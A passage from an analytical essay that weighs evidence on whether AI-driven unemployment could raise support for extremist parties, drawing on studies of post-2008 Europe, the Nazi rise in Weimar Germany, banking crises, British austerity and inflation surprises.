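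These are local effects, and a little arithmetic suggests that the people who lost their jobs can't account for all of them. Suppose 60 of every 100 adults in a region are working or looking for work. A one-point rise in the unemployment rate then means 0.6 more unemployed people per 100 adults. If all of them switched to a populist party, and voted as often as everyone else, the party would gain 0.6 points. The lowest estimate from Algan and colleagues is 0.9. (More people pass through unemployment in a year than are unemployed on any one day, so this is not proof.)

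Young people suffered more from the rise in unemployment, but the link between regional unemployment and anti-establishment attitudes was somewhat stronger among older people, who also lost more trust in political institutions. Surveys have given conflicting results on whether unemployed people themselves are more likely to vote for the radical right, and some found them less likely to do so. Unemployment could still have a strong effect on how an area votes even if its effect on the unemployed themselves is weak.

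#### Staying at home or turning left

Some of the people hit hardest by unemployment stop voting. Algan and colleagues found that a five-point rise in unemployment was associated with a fall in turnout of about 2.5 points, although the construction method did not confirm this. Lower turnout can raise a populist party's share even if the party gains no votes. If 700 of 1,000 registered voters turn out and 175 of them choose the populists, the party has 25%. If 25 supporters of other parties stay at home, its share rises to 25.9%. This 0.9-point gain is well short of the 4.6 points that Algan and colleagues' fixed-effects estimates imply for a five-point rise in unemployment, so abstention alone would not account for the result.

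Others turn to the radical left. In *Beyond the 2008 Great Recession*, Gomez and Ramiro combined surveys of individual voters with national unemployment figures for 56 elections in 15 European countries between 1996 and 2016. Higher unemployment made people more likely to vote for radical-left parties. The effect was similar among left-wing voters and others, and whether social democrats had been in government made little difference. Gomez and Ramiro argue that these parties benefit when voters worry about jobs because they focus mainly on jobs and redistribution. The study included only countries where a radical-left party had won seats, so the result may not apply to a country such as the United States. In Europe's formerly communist countries, however, Algan and colleagues found that unemployment reduced the radical-left vote.

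Economic hardship can draw votes away from the radical right, because its main subject is immigration. In Sipma's thesis, which compared European regions in 2009 and 2014, people in places with worse economic conditions gave more importance to the economy, and this reduced the radical right's vote. Harteveld explains that hardship may increase hostility to immigrants but also make voters want a party they trust with the economy. These effects partly cancel, so the average effect could be close to zero even if unemployment is changing many people's minds.

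#### Workers who fear for their jobs

Workers who might lose their jobs may matter more to the radical right's success than people who have already lost them. Researchers writing in ProMarket, an economics publication, studied the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party whose vote share rose from 12.9% in 2014 to 17.5% in 2018. The party began growing before the 2015 refugee crisis, and the researchers instead connect its growth to the financial crisis and to economic reforms by a center-right coalition. They found that the party did better in municipalities and neighborhoods where these events hit harder, even after accounting for immigration. They highlight "vulnerable insiders", workers at higher risk of losing their jobs.

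Abou-Chadi and Kurer (2021) argue in *Economic Risk within the Household and Voting for the Radical Right* that researchers should look at households instead of treating voters as separate individuals. They combined labor market data with surveys from several countries and found that the effect of working in a high-unemployment occupation on radical right voting depends on the household. In his thesis, Sipma found a similar pattern using a Dutch survey that followed people from 2007 to 2019. People whose partner had a better economic position were less likely to support the Party for Freedom, whatever their own situation. A study that looks only at individuals would miss this protection and the anxiety of someone whose partner's job is at risk.

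Fear of losing a job is hard to interpret, however. In the thesis, people who felt insecure at work were more likely to support the radical right, partly because they saw immigrants as a threat to their jobs. But feeling insecure had little to do with holding an objectively insecure job. Perhaps people who already support a radical-right party feel insecure because they believe its message that their jobs are in danger.

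Sirus Dehdari, a political scientist whose earlier research connected economic distress in Sweden with far-right votes, distinguishes the trigger of a political reaction from its channel in *Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors in boosting support* (Equitable Growth, 2025). The trigger is the event that changes someone's circumstances, such as a layoff or a higher risk of one. The channel is how that person makes sense of the event and comes to support a party. A laid-off worker, even one replaced by a machine, might blame immigrants for taking jobs, worry about competing with them for benefits, or decide that a distant elite has let the town decline.

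Dehdari describes a Swedish study of workplaces in which, as immigrant co-workers became more visible, opposition to immigration rose in insecure occupations, such as office and customer service clerks, and fell in secure ones, such as managers. Chatbots threaten the kind of work that clerks and customer service staff do. If AI makes their jobs less secure, some of them may become more hostile to immigrants, even though immigrants did not cause the insecurity.

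### Applying the estimates to a five-point rise

Suppose AI raises a country's unemployment rate from 5% to 10%. Multiplying the estimates of Algan and colleagues by five gives the following gains in vote share.

| Method | Populist parties | Far-right parties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, same trends across Europe | 5.4 points | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Fixed effects, separate trends for four parts of Europe | 4.6 points | 2.2 points |
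| Construction as instrument, same trends | 10.3 points | 4.1 points (not significant) |
| Construction as instrument, separate trends | 17.6 points | 9.0 points |

The second row is a reasonable middle estimate for the far right. In the average European region after 2008, far-right parties had about 12% of the vote, so a gain of 2.2 points would take them to about 14%. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 points. A gain of 2.2 points could matter in a close election, but it would leave most governing coalitions in place. The bottom row would take the far right to 21%, enough in many countries to make it hard to form a government without them. The argument about AI depends more on which row is right than on whether the effect exists.

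Readers have good reason to distrust every row, because the estimates compare regions with one another, which removes the effect of anything that happens to all of them at once. If AI raised unemployment by five points everywhere, voters might blame the national government in a way that these comparisons can't detect. Or they might blame it less, because people in other regions would be doing just as badly.

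Multiplying by five also assumes that each additional point of unemployment has the same effect, although the hardest-hit regions account for much of the European result. How people lose their jobs may matter too. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) compares similar workers on either side of the layoff cutoff created by a Swedish rule that firms must lay off their newest staff first. Workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had permanently lower earnings, while the earnings of those who lost them in smaller layoffs recovered fully. Cederlöf didn't study voting. But if lasting losses are what turn people against the established parties, losing a few jobs to AI at each of a thousand firms could do less political damage than losing the same number in factory closures.

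The people affected would be different too. Algan and colleagues found that rising unemployment damaged trust in political institutions more among people without a degree, whereas AI may displace many graduates. The European shock also came with falling output and, in the worst-hit countries, austerity, but AI layoffs may come with neither.

Finally, how unemployment affects voting depends on which parties exist. In Italy, people whose jobs had suffered from foreign competition had been voting for the radical right, but many switched to the Five Star Movement once it appeared. The same rise in unemployment could therefore help the far right in one country and a new party that accepts democracy in another.

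## The rise of the Nazi party as a test of rival economic causes

The regions that lost the most jobs after 2008 were mostly in countries that also made severe spending cuts, so it is hard to tell whether the job losses or the cuts changed how people voted. It is also hard to separate the causes of the Nazi party's rise in the Weimar Republic (the German democracy of 1919 to 1933), the example people cite most often when they warn about mass unemployment. Popular explanations include unemployment, austerity, bank failures and the runaway inflation of 1923. Economists have tested each by comparing German cities and districts.

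Unemployment and the Nazi vote rose together. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of unemployed grew from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932.

| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Main events since the previous election |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | under 3% | Economic boom |
| September 1930 | 18% | Depression begins; first austerity decree |
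| July 1932 | 37% | Bank failures; more austerity |
| November 1932 | 33% | A new government eases austerity |
| March 1933 | 44% | Hitler becomes chancellor; violence and intimidation during the campaign |

Unemployment alone probably does not explain the Nazis' rise. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues note that unemployed workers were more likely to vote for the Communists than for the Nazis. Unemployment was also very high in the United States, but voters there did not turn to extremist parties on anything like the same scale.

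The American comparison shows that high unemployment is not enough to bring an extremist party to power, but unemployment may still have contributed in Germany, where voters already had large extremist parties to choose from. The comparison weakens some of the rival explanations just as much, since thousands of American banks failed in the same years.

### Who moved to the Nazis

Germany had a secret ballot, and no reliable surveys of voters survive, so nobody knows directly how the unemployed voted. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) estimated their votes from census figures and the results of six elections in 681 areas. They used ecological inference, a way of working out how individuals behaved from the totals for the places where they lived.

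A town's vote and unemployment totals sometimes limit how its unemployed could have voted. If 200 of a town's 1,000 voters are unemployed and 900 people vote Nazi, at least 100 of the unemployed must have done so. If only 300 people vote Nazi, anywhere from 0 to 200 of them could be unemployed, and researchers need a statistical model to narrow the range.

King and colleagues found that most groups swung toward the Nazis by similar amounts, as usually happens when a party surges nationally. The unemployed, however, gave the party less support than the average voter did. They leaned toward the Communists or, in Protestant areas, also toward the Social Democrats. The strongest Nazi support came from people whom King and colleagues call the working poor. These were the self-employed, such as shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers, along with domestic workers and people who helped in a family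 business. The Depression had cut their incomes, but they were at little risk of unemployment. The Communists wanted to expropriate property, which had little appeal to someone who owned a shop, while the Nazis promised to protect it. (Many Catholic domestic workers stayed loyal to the Center Party, which had close ties to the Church.)

Their estimates of how people switched parties between 1930 and July 1932 fit this account. In Protestant areas, only 1% to 2% of Communist voters moved to the Nazis, compared with about half of the people who had stayed at home or voted for a minor party in 1930.

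Some of the detailed estimates are hard to believe. The model implies that, where unemployment was high, nearly all self-employed people in Protestant areas voted Nazi, while those in Catholic areas strongly supported the Social Democrats and the Center Party. King and colleagues could not explain the Catholic result. The broad contrast between the unemployed and the self-employed is more reliable, because earlier researchers also found that the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists.

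This contrast does not rule out unemployment as a cause of extremism. The Communists also rejected parliamentary democracy, so the unemployed who turned to them were voting for an extremist party too. In July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together won more than half of the votes, so no parliamentary majority was possible without one of them. Unemployment could also have changed how people who still had work voted. A grocer whose customers lose their jobs earns less and may vote differently. AI might affect voters in a similar way if it cut the earnings of freelancers and small firms.

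### Brüning's cuts

Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, used emergency decrees to balance the budget. The decrees raised nearly all the main national taxes, cut civil servants' pay and excluded many people from unemployment relief. Between 1930 and 1932, after adjusting for prices, spending fell by 8% for the German states and 14% for the national government. Brüning hoped that visible suffering would win sympathy abroad and help end the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. Germans called him the "Hunger Chancellor". After the last of his decrees, Hitler predicted in a pamphlet that the decree would "help my party to victory".

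Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tested whether the Nazis gained more where austerity was harsher. They studied the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933, using spending figures for 98 cities and tax figures for 1,024 districts. City fixed effects ruled out lasting differences, such as religion, as an explanation. They also controlled for unemployment and for economic output, measured by new housing construction.

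In the main analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in city spending was associated with a fall of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations in the Nazi vote. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the vote would fall by about 4 points. All four versions of this estimate were statistically significant, including one that compared only cities in the same state in the same year and one that compared only cities in the same smaller administrative division in the same year.

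A city might still have cut spending because its economy was collapsing, and voters might have reacted to the collapse rather than the cuts. To separate the two, the researchers used an instrumental variable, the share of each city's 1929 spending that came from national transfers. Suppose transfers paid for 40% of Northtown's budget and 10% of Southtown's, and the national government then cut all transfers by a quarter. Northtown would lose 10% of its budget and Southtown 2.5%, whatever was happening in their local economies. Across the four elections, the estimate was −0.68 with the instrument and −0.55 without it. The method is valid only if cities that relied more on transfers had no other reason to turn to the Nazis. The researchers found that reliance on transfers was unrelated to religion, unemployment or construction, which supports this assumption but can't rule out every other reason.

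They then compared 1,080 pairs of neighboring districts on opposite sides of state borders. The districts in each pair had similar economies and politics, but their state governments taxed and spent differently. The Nazis generally did better on the side where the state collected more tax relative to its spending. However, the states also ran the police, so policies other than austerity could also differ across a border.

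The tax evidence is less consistent. The Nazis gained more in districts where income taxes took a growing share of income. For taxes withheld from wages, the effect was clear from September 1930 to March 1933 but almost zero from September 1930 to the two 1932 elections. The 1932 comparison is the better test because the March 1933 election was not free.

Health and welfare cuts had the strongest link to the Nazi vote. In the larger cities the Nazis also did better where death rates had risen more. In the district data, tax rises had a larger effect in rural areas and in places with many self-employed people, which fits the findings of King and colleagues.

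### Why an uncertain estimate is not a zero

The main analysis of cities also produced three estimates for unemployment, ranging from 0.26 to 0.57. Two were larger than any of the estimates for spending, but only one of the three was statistically significant. It would be wrong to conclude from this that austerity mattered and unemployment didn't.

The margin of error around the 0.57 estimate of unemployment's effect runs from slightly below zero to about 1.3. The data are therefore compatible with unemployment having no effect, but also with an effect three times as large as that of spending, so the lack of a clear result doesn't show that unemployment didn't matter. The one significant estimate, 0.56, came from comparing cities within the same administrative division, which is arguably the most careful of the three comparisons.

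Other results in the same paper make unemployment look more important. In the tables that test the transfer instrument, the estimates for unemployment range from 0.65 to 1.01. All are significant and at least about as large as the estimates for spending. But in the tax analysis the estimates are negative, which would mean that the Nazis did worse where unemployment rose. That analysis used unemployment figures for whole states, so industrial and farming districts in the same state got the same figure. Once the researchers allowed for districts sharing a figure, the negative estimates were no longer significant. The estimates from the border comparison are positive but mostly not significant.

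Galofré-Vilà and colleagues designed their study to measure the effect of austerity. They had an instrument for spending but included unemployment only as a control, so confounders could bias the estimated effect of unemployment in either direction.

Unemployment may also have caused some of the austerity. People without jobs pay less tax and need more relief, and after 1930 German cities and states could not borrow abroad to cover the gap. An analysis that holds spending constant leaves out this part of unemployment's effect. That is appropriate for testing premise 2, which says that unemployment by itself raises extremist votes. But job losses could still have done political damage in Germany through the budget, and a government able to borrow might have prevented some of it.

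### Failing banks

In July 1931 Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed after a large textile company defaulted on its loans. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from other banks too, and the banks closed for three weeks. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) compares 209 cities, just under half of which had a Danatbank branch or local firms with substantial ties to the bank. Before the collapse, unemployment and the Nazi vote had followed similar paths in both groups of cities. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazis gained 2.9 percentage points more in the Danatbank cities than in the others, compared with an average gain of 17 points across all the cities.

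Unemployment also rose more in the Danatbank cities after the collapse, so the bank's failure is a confounder in studies of how unemployment affects voting.

Lost income explains little of the extra Nazi vote. Doerr and colleagues found that incomes fell by about 8 percentage points more in Danatbank cities. But each 10-point fall in income was associated with only 0.4 points of additional Nazi vote, so the income losses would account for about 0.3 of the 2.9 extra points. The true share may be higher, because the researchers had income figures only for 1928 and 1934, not for the worst years in between.

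Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis as Danatbank and did about as much damage to local incomes, yet the Nazis made no detectable extra gain in its cities (an estimated −0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6). Doerr and colleagues suggest that the difference lay in whom people blamed. Nazi newspapers made a scapegoat of Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish. The Danatbank effect was 6 points in cities where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before the First World War, and 1.9 points elsewhere.

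The two bank failures damaged incomes equally but had different political effects. In Dehdari's terms, a similar trigger worked through a different channel. If the same is true of unemployment, its effect on votes depends partly on whether a party can blame it on someone voters are ready to hold responsible.

The bank's failure accounts for only a small part of the Nazi surge. If it added 2.9 points to the party's gain in 46% of the cities, it explains about 1.3 points of the average gain of 17. However, the panic may also have frightened voters in every city, which a comparison between cities can't detect.

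### The hyperinflation of 1923

Galofré-Vilà (2023), in *Spoils of War*, studied the political legacy of the German hyperinflation of 1923, when prices rose by as much as a trillionfold, and found no connection between inflation and the Nazi vote. The study used prices in more than 500 cities and the results of seven elections between 1924 and 1933. Many people trace Hitler's rise to the hyperinflation, but Rauchway (2023), in *Price levels and the Nazi vote*, objects that this ignores a ten-year gap and a severe deflation in between.

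*Scarring through the 1923 German hyperinflation* (Galofré Vilà, 2024), a study of 280 cities, found that the inflation raised death rates. But that suffering apparently did not turn into Nazi votes years later. From late 1931, the Social Democrats and Communists campaigned against the Nazis by warning that a Nazi government would bring inflation back. Many Germans have since confused the two crises. In a survey that Galofré Vilà cites, about half thought of the Great Depression as a time of high inflation, although prices were falling.

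Comparing cities could miss some of the damage here too, because savings in marks became worthless everywhere, which may have hurt trust in the republic across the country. The inflation may also have helped the Nazis indirectly. Brüning refused to do anything that might raise prices because he remembered 1923, which led him to austerity. Still, if local inflation had no direct effect on the Nazi vote, the troubles of the Depression itself, including unemployment, may account for more of it.

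### What one country can show

All German cities had the same constitution, parties and peace treaty, so these can't explain why the Nazis gained more in one city than in another. That makes it easier to isolate local causes. But comparing cities can't show how much these national conditions contributed to the Nazis' rise, or whether job losses would have had the same effect in a country without a Nazi party.

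The studies of austerity and bank failure also start late, measuring changes from the September 1930 election, when the Nazis already won 18% of the vote. Almost half of their rise between 1928 and July 1932 had happened by then. Brüning had issued his first austerity decree only two months before the 1930 election, and Danatbank had not yet failed. Some historians read the result as a quick rejection of Brüning's policies. Unemployment had been rising for longer, so it is a plausible cause of the early surge, but the falling incomes of people who still had work are also a plausible cause.

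The Nazi vote fell from 37% to 33% in November 1932, after Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, introduced tax credits and public works. This dip is also hard to interpret because several explanations fit it. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues connect it to the easing of austerity, but they note that the economy was also improving and that an international conference had in effect canceled reparations. King and colleagues found that most of the voters the Nazis lost stayed at home, so some may have been tired of voting, as this was the second national election in four months. Unemployment could also explain the dip if voters respond to whether it is getting worse, as Algan and colleagues found in Europe after 2008.

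*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) used evidence from more countries and also linked economic decline to far-right votes, but found that longer-run conditions mattered, not just a bad year or two.

Hitler's rise to power depended on President Paul von Hindenburg as well as on votes. Hindenburg refused to make him chancellor in the summer of 1932, when the Nazis had 37% of the vote, and appointed him the following January, when they had 33%.

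## Austerity, financial crises and inflation as separate causes

In Germany, mass unemployment, budget cuts and bank failures all came within about three years. Elsewhere, some recessions pass without a bank failure, some governments cut spending while the economy grows, and prices can jump when nearly everyone has work. Such cases help show how much political damage each problem does by itself.

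### How these troubles cause one another

When banks fail, firms lose access to credit and lay people off. The unemployed pay less tax and claim more benefits, and the government may also have to rescue the banks, so its deficit grows. If the government then cuts spending, teachers and builders lose their jobs and spend less, and unemployment rises again. Inflation can start a similar sequence, because central banks raise interest rates to slow it, and firms then borrow and hire less.

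To isolate one cause, researchers usually control for the others by comparing places that are alike in those respects. This is right for a confounder, but it is a mistake when the factor held constant is a result of the cause under study. Suppose a government cuts a region's grant and the extremist vote rises 4 points, 1 from anger about closed clinics and 3 from job losses caused by the cut. Researchers who compare only regions with equal unemployment will estimate that the cut added 1 point. That is the effect the cut would have had if nobody had lost a job, but it leaves out the 3 points that came from job losses.

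The same control can mislead in a less obvious way. A region with a deep cut would normally have higher unemployment than one without. If their unemployment is the same, the region without a cut has probably had some other misfortune, such as a factory closure. People are then unhappy in both regions, so the cut may look harmless in the comparison.

In a study of unemployment, spending cuts can be either a confounder or a consequence. If the cuts came first and caused the layoffs, researchers must control for them, or they will blame unemployment for anger over cuts to clinics. If the layoffs came first and drained the budget, as may have happened in Germany, the cuts are one of the ways unemployment causes harm.

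In most slumps, unemployment, austerity, financial crises and inflation affect one another within a year or two, and no choice of controls can separate their effects. The more convincing studies therefore look for a spending cut, bank failure or price rise that local unemployment did not cause.

### Financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. It counts only systemic banking crises, with runs, mass defaults and forced mergers or rescues, and leaves out stock market and currency crashes. On average, far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. The far left made no significant gain.

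The study's count of the far right starts in 1919 and includes both fascists and populist parties such as the Dutch Party for Freedom. After the Second World War most of the gains went to the populists, so the result for that period is mainly about the radical right, and less about parties that reject democracy. The result also holds when the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis are excluded. In Sweden, for example, far-right parties had less than 1% of the vote in 1988. A banking crisis began in 1990, and in 1991 they won 6.8%, with 25 seats going to a newly founded party.

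Banking crises usually bring recessions, so voters might have been reacting to the recession. Funke and colleagues therefore compared recessions that came with a banking crisis with those that did not, and looked separately at the deepest recessions without one. The table gives the change in the far-right vote five years after the downturn began, as a percentage of the party's earlier vote. (The researchers measured changes on a logarithmic scale, which slightly understates large rises.)

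| Type of downturn | All years | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a banking crisis | +33% | +38% | +36% |
| Recession without a banking crisis | +8% (marginally significant) | +22% | +9% (not significant) |
| Severe recession without a banking crisis | +12% (not significant) | +26% | +29% (not significant) |

The first column supports the study's main claim, that banking crises send voters to the far right and other recessions hardly do. The other columns support it less clearly. Between the wars, the far right also made large gains after recessions without a banking crisis, an exception the researchers acknowledge. After 1950, the five-year estimate for severe recessions without a banking crisis is nearly as large as the one for banking crises, but so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from a moderate fall to a rise of three quarters. The contrast is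 clearer two years into a postwar downturn, when the far right had gained about 23% if there was a banking crisis and nothing if there was only a severe recession.

The study shows fairly well that mild postwar recessions did little to help the far right, but that finding may not apply to an unemployment rate of 10% to 20%, which would not be mild.

The study also does not measure unemployment. It defines a recession as a fall in output per person, and its estimates control for growth and inflation. Technological unemployment could take the form of mass layoffs in a growing economy, which would not count as a recession. The result is therefore evidence that bank failures do political damage beyond the lost output, but it does not show whether job losses do too.

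Funke and colleagues suggest why banking crises might differ from other slumps, though they did not test the explanations. Voters may excuse a slump that follows an oil shock or a natural disaster, but see a banking crisis as the fault of politicians and bankers. Bailouts are also unpopular, and debtors and creditors fight over who should take the losses. In severe postwar recessions without a crisis, support for the government rose for a time. If blame is the explanation, AI layoffs might resemble a banking crisis more than an oil shock, because particular firms would have built the systems and particular executives would have chosen to use them. A government that had subsidized the industry would also find it hard to blame bad luck.

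#### Weaker governments, for a while

The parties in government lose votes after a banking crisis as well. Since 1950, their combined vote share has been 4.4 points lower in the five years after a crisis than at other times, and parliaments have had about one more party. Funke and colleagues also found that the probability that two randomly chosen members of parliament belong to different parties rose by an average of 0.06 after postwar crises. The increase would be about the same if a new party took 7 seats in a 100-seat parliament that had been split evenly between two parties, leaving them with 47 and 46. The probability would rise from about 0.51 to 0.57.

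This average may be too high. It comes from comparing the years after a crisis with all other years since 1950, so it would also include any general trend toward more parties. When the researchers instead followed each country from the start of the recession, they found that the index rose by only 1.6% in five years. Before the Second World War, there was no clear fragmentation after crises.

The study's findings on fragmentation bear most directly on premises 3 and 4, because fragmentation can weaken a government without any extremist taking office. In postwar countries recovering from a crisis, governments with a vote share 14.5 percentage points lower had about one extra major government crisis every three years. The estimate is based on only 106 country-years, and weak governments may have more crises for other reasons.

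Most of these effects fade. The far right's gain peaks around the fifth year and is no longer distinguishable from zero after the eighth. By the tenth year, almost everything is back near its earlier level, though the best estimate for the far right is still a gain of up to 20%. The increase in the number of parties lasts longest. A disturbance of five to eight years is historically brief, but it could cover the whole period in which governments first have to supervise very capable AI. Banking crises also end, and nobody knows whether the reaction would fade on the same schedule if the jobs never came back.

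### Austerity

Governments tend to cut spending when the economy is already in trouble, so it is hard to tell whether voters are reacting to the cuts or to the economy. *The Political Costs of Austerity* (Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa, 2023) addresses this problem in a study of 124 European regions. Its instrument combines national decisions to reduce a deficit with how much each region's public spending usually changes when national spending changes. The study used only decisions that were not responses to the current state of the economy. If spending normally falls 1.5% in one region and 0.5% in another when national spending falls 1%, a 2% national cut should reduce spending by 3% in the first region and 1% in the second, whatever the state of their local economies.

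"The Political Costs of Austerity" found that a 1% cut in regional public spending raised the vote share of extreme parties by about 3 percentage points, lowered turnout and made the vote more fragmented. The effect on extreme parties is very large and can't hold for cuts of every size, since a 20% cut would give them 60 extra points. The method would also exaggerate the effect of spending if the regions most exposed to national cuts were also most exposed to the tax rises that often accompany them.

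Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that austerity in Europe helped populist parties in regions with many low-skilled, manufacturing and routine jobs. The radical right gained there, but the radical left did not. In the published version of the study, austerity had little effect in other regions. Future cuts had no apparent effect on present votes, which is reassuring because if places heading for austerity had been turning populist anyway, the shift should have appeared before the cuts.

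Their explanation is that public spending works as insurance. People in secure jobs hardly notice when it shrinks, while people whose jobs are at risk lose protection just when they may need it. If so, it is a little artificial to measure the damage from unemployment and austerity separately and add the two together, because each could make the other worse.

#### Britain after 2010

The best-known case is Britain, where a Conservative-led coalition began cutting welfare in 2010. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2018) reports that local districts' spending per person fell by 23.4% in real terms in five years, with cuts ranging from 6.2% to 46.3% across districts. According to Fetzer's summary of the research, the welfare reforms cost the average working-age adult about £440 a year, with average losses of £914 in Blackpool and £177 in the City of London.

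Fetzer, an economist, used these differences to estimate how much the cuts helped the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a right-wing populist party that campaigned to leave the European Union. His method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in UKIP's vote share in places with large cuts to the change in places with small ones. For example, if one district loses £900 per adult and UKIP gains 15 points there, while another loses £200 and UKIP gains 8, the extra £700 went with 7 extra points, or 1 point per £100. An average loss of £440 would then account for 4.4 points. Fetzer's actual estimates for the average district are 3.6 points in the 2014 European election and 11.6 points in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum on EU membership.

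Leave won that referendum by 3.8 points, so it would have lost if about 2 in every 100 voters had switched to Remain. Fetzer originally calculated that Leave's share could have been up to 9.5 points lower without austerity. In LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), Fetzer attributes 6 to 11 of Leave's 52 points to protest votes caused by austerity and about 35 to lifelong opponents of membership.

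The method assumes that, without the cuts, UKIP would have grown equally in both kinds of district. McKay and Bailey (2018), in *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof*, give a reason to doubt this. After 2010, UKIP stopped concentrating on middle-class Conservatives and went after poorer and less educated voters, campaigning on their doorsteps. The poorest districts had the deepest cuts, so this new strategy could produce the same pattern. McKay and Bailey also note that the largest estimates come from local elections. Despite their headline, they accept that the effect estimated from European elections might have been enough to change the referendum result.

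Fetzer's evidence on individuals partly addresses this. A survey that followed the same 40,000 households between 2009 and 2015 shows people moving toward UKIP when a particular reform affected them. One reform, the "bedroom tax", reduced housing benefit for tenants in social housing who had a spare bedroom. Affected tenants fell behind on rent and became more likely to support UKIP. Doorstep campaigning is unlikely to explain this, because there is no obvious reason it would win over tenants with a spare bedroom but not their neighbors without one.

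But McKay and Bailey estimate that only about 10% of the population lost benefits directly, and report that these people were 7% more likely to favor leaving. If that means 7 percentage points, the direct effect on the national result was about 0.7 points, less than the 1.9 needed. The rest of Fetzer's estimate has to come from people who saw the cuts around them, and the evidence for that is the district comparison that McKay and Bailey dispute.

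#### Lost services, lost jobs or distrust

The bedroom tax shows that austerity can sway voters without costing them their jobs. Germany in the early 1930s suggests the same, since cuts to health and welfare had the strongest link to the Nazi vote. But in Europe as a whole, Gabriel and colleagues found that cuts also lowered output, employment and wages, so some of the votes they attribute to austerity were due to unemployment. That part of their result supports premise 2.

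Recession doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because mainstream parties lost more support in recessions caused by austerity than in other recessions. Gabriel and colleagues link the difference to distrust. In Fetzer's data, too, people who lost benefits became more likely to report that they have no say in government and that officials don't care. McKay and Bailey suspect that support for UKIP partly led to distrust, rather than the reverse. UKIP's leader, Nigel Farage, talked constantly about corrupt elites, and supporters may have learned their distrust from him.

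Even if Fetzer is right about the direction, services and jobs probably both affect votes through distrust, so distrust is not a separate third cause. A study that controlled for distrust would make the same mistake as one that controls for unemployment when measuring the effect of a cut.

According to Fetzer, pay for people with few qualifications had been falling behind long before austerity, but until 2010 rising welfare payments made up much of the difference. UKIP's surge in poorer areas came only after welfare stopped filling that gap. Fetzer argues that the cuts activated old grievances, some of them possibly due to automation. The evidence is suggestive, since much else changed in Britain around 2010, but it fits the idea that lost work does less political damage while something replaces the income.

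### Inflation

Voters may mind inflation more when it is higher than they had reason to expect. Federle, Mohr and Schularick tested this in *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes* (2024), using 365 elections in 18 rich countries between 1948 and 2023. If forecasters predict 3% inflation and prices rise 8%, the surprise is 5 points. The researchers added up the surprises over each parliamentary term, leaving out the election year, and controlled for actual inflation, growth and banking crises.

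A surprise of 10 points raised the combined vote of extremist and populist parties, left and right, by 1.7 percentage points at the next election. The increase was 2.8 points when real wages (pay after allowing for prices) had grown more slowly than the country's average, and a statistically insignificant 1.3 points when they had kept up. These two effects could easily be the same size, because the margin of error runs from about half a point to 5 points for the first and from slightly below zero to about 3 points for the second. The results therefore don't establish that falling living standards explain the effect, although that is an obvious explanation.

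A 10-point surprise is also large. The Kiel Institute's *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections* gives a more familiar case. Three years of unexpectedly high inflation and weak growth in Germany had probably added about 2 points to the radical vote.

*Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?* (Riaño and Trebbi, 2026) gives more support to the idea that pay matters most. It compares American counties within the same state between 2021 and 2024. Republicans gained more where real wages had fallen. Higher inflation did not predict their gains in the same way, though it was still somewhat linked to the presidential vote. The Republicans were the main opposition party for most of that time, so the study is evidence about voters punishing a government, but it doesn't show that falling pay drives people to parties outside the system.

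Other American studies also found that local price differences mattered little. EIG's *An inflation puzzle of the 2024 election* describes a swing to the Republicans that was largely uniform and unrelated to local inflation. The political scientist Patrick Flavin found only a tiny link. According to PsyPost's *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse*, local inflation one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.07 to 0.15 points more for Trump.

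Inflation may still have contributed to the 2024 result, because people heard about rising prices even where local prices rose less. For *Inflation and Incumbent Support* (2025), Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg ran an experiment in the week before the election. They asked some Americans how much prices had risen before asking them to rate the Biden administration, and asked others afterwards. Thinking about prices first lowered the average rating from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 10. Republicans, most of whom already gave very low ratings, did not change theirs. The experiment shows that attention to prices reduces support for a government, but not how many votes the government loses as a result.

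For AI, the finding about real wages matters more than the one about prices. If voters react to real wages, political trouble could start even if premise 1 is false, and before AI displaces many people. TCF's *Remember the Vibecession?* lists the AI industry's energy use among the causes of rising US living costs in 2026, alongside war and tariffs.

In the data from Federle and colleagues, each point of growth above the forecast lowered the extremist and populist vote by about 0.24 points, though this estimate is only marginally significant. At that rate, 3 points of unexpected growth from AI over a term would lower the vote by about 0.7 points. But unexpected growth in the past also raised real wages, so these elections provide no evidence about how people would vote in a boom where output jumps and pay falls.

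### Comparing the sizes

Federle and colleagues' main result is a 15% increase in the radical vote after a 10-point inflation surprise, and Funke and colleagues report an increase of about 30% for the far right after financial crises. The two effects are almost the same size in percentage points, because the percentages have different starting points. The 15% is relative to the combined vote for all extremist and populist parties, which was typically 11% or 12%, so it comes to 1.7 points. The 30% applies to the far right alone, and if the far right starts from 6% of the vote, it comes to 1.8 points.

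The size of the surprise is also an arbitrary choice. If Federle and colleagues had reported the effect of a 20-point surprise, the figure would have been about 30%. The size of a banking crisis can't be varied in this way, because the data show only whether one happened. The studies also cover different years, and one measures the effect at the next election while the other measures it five years ahead.

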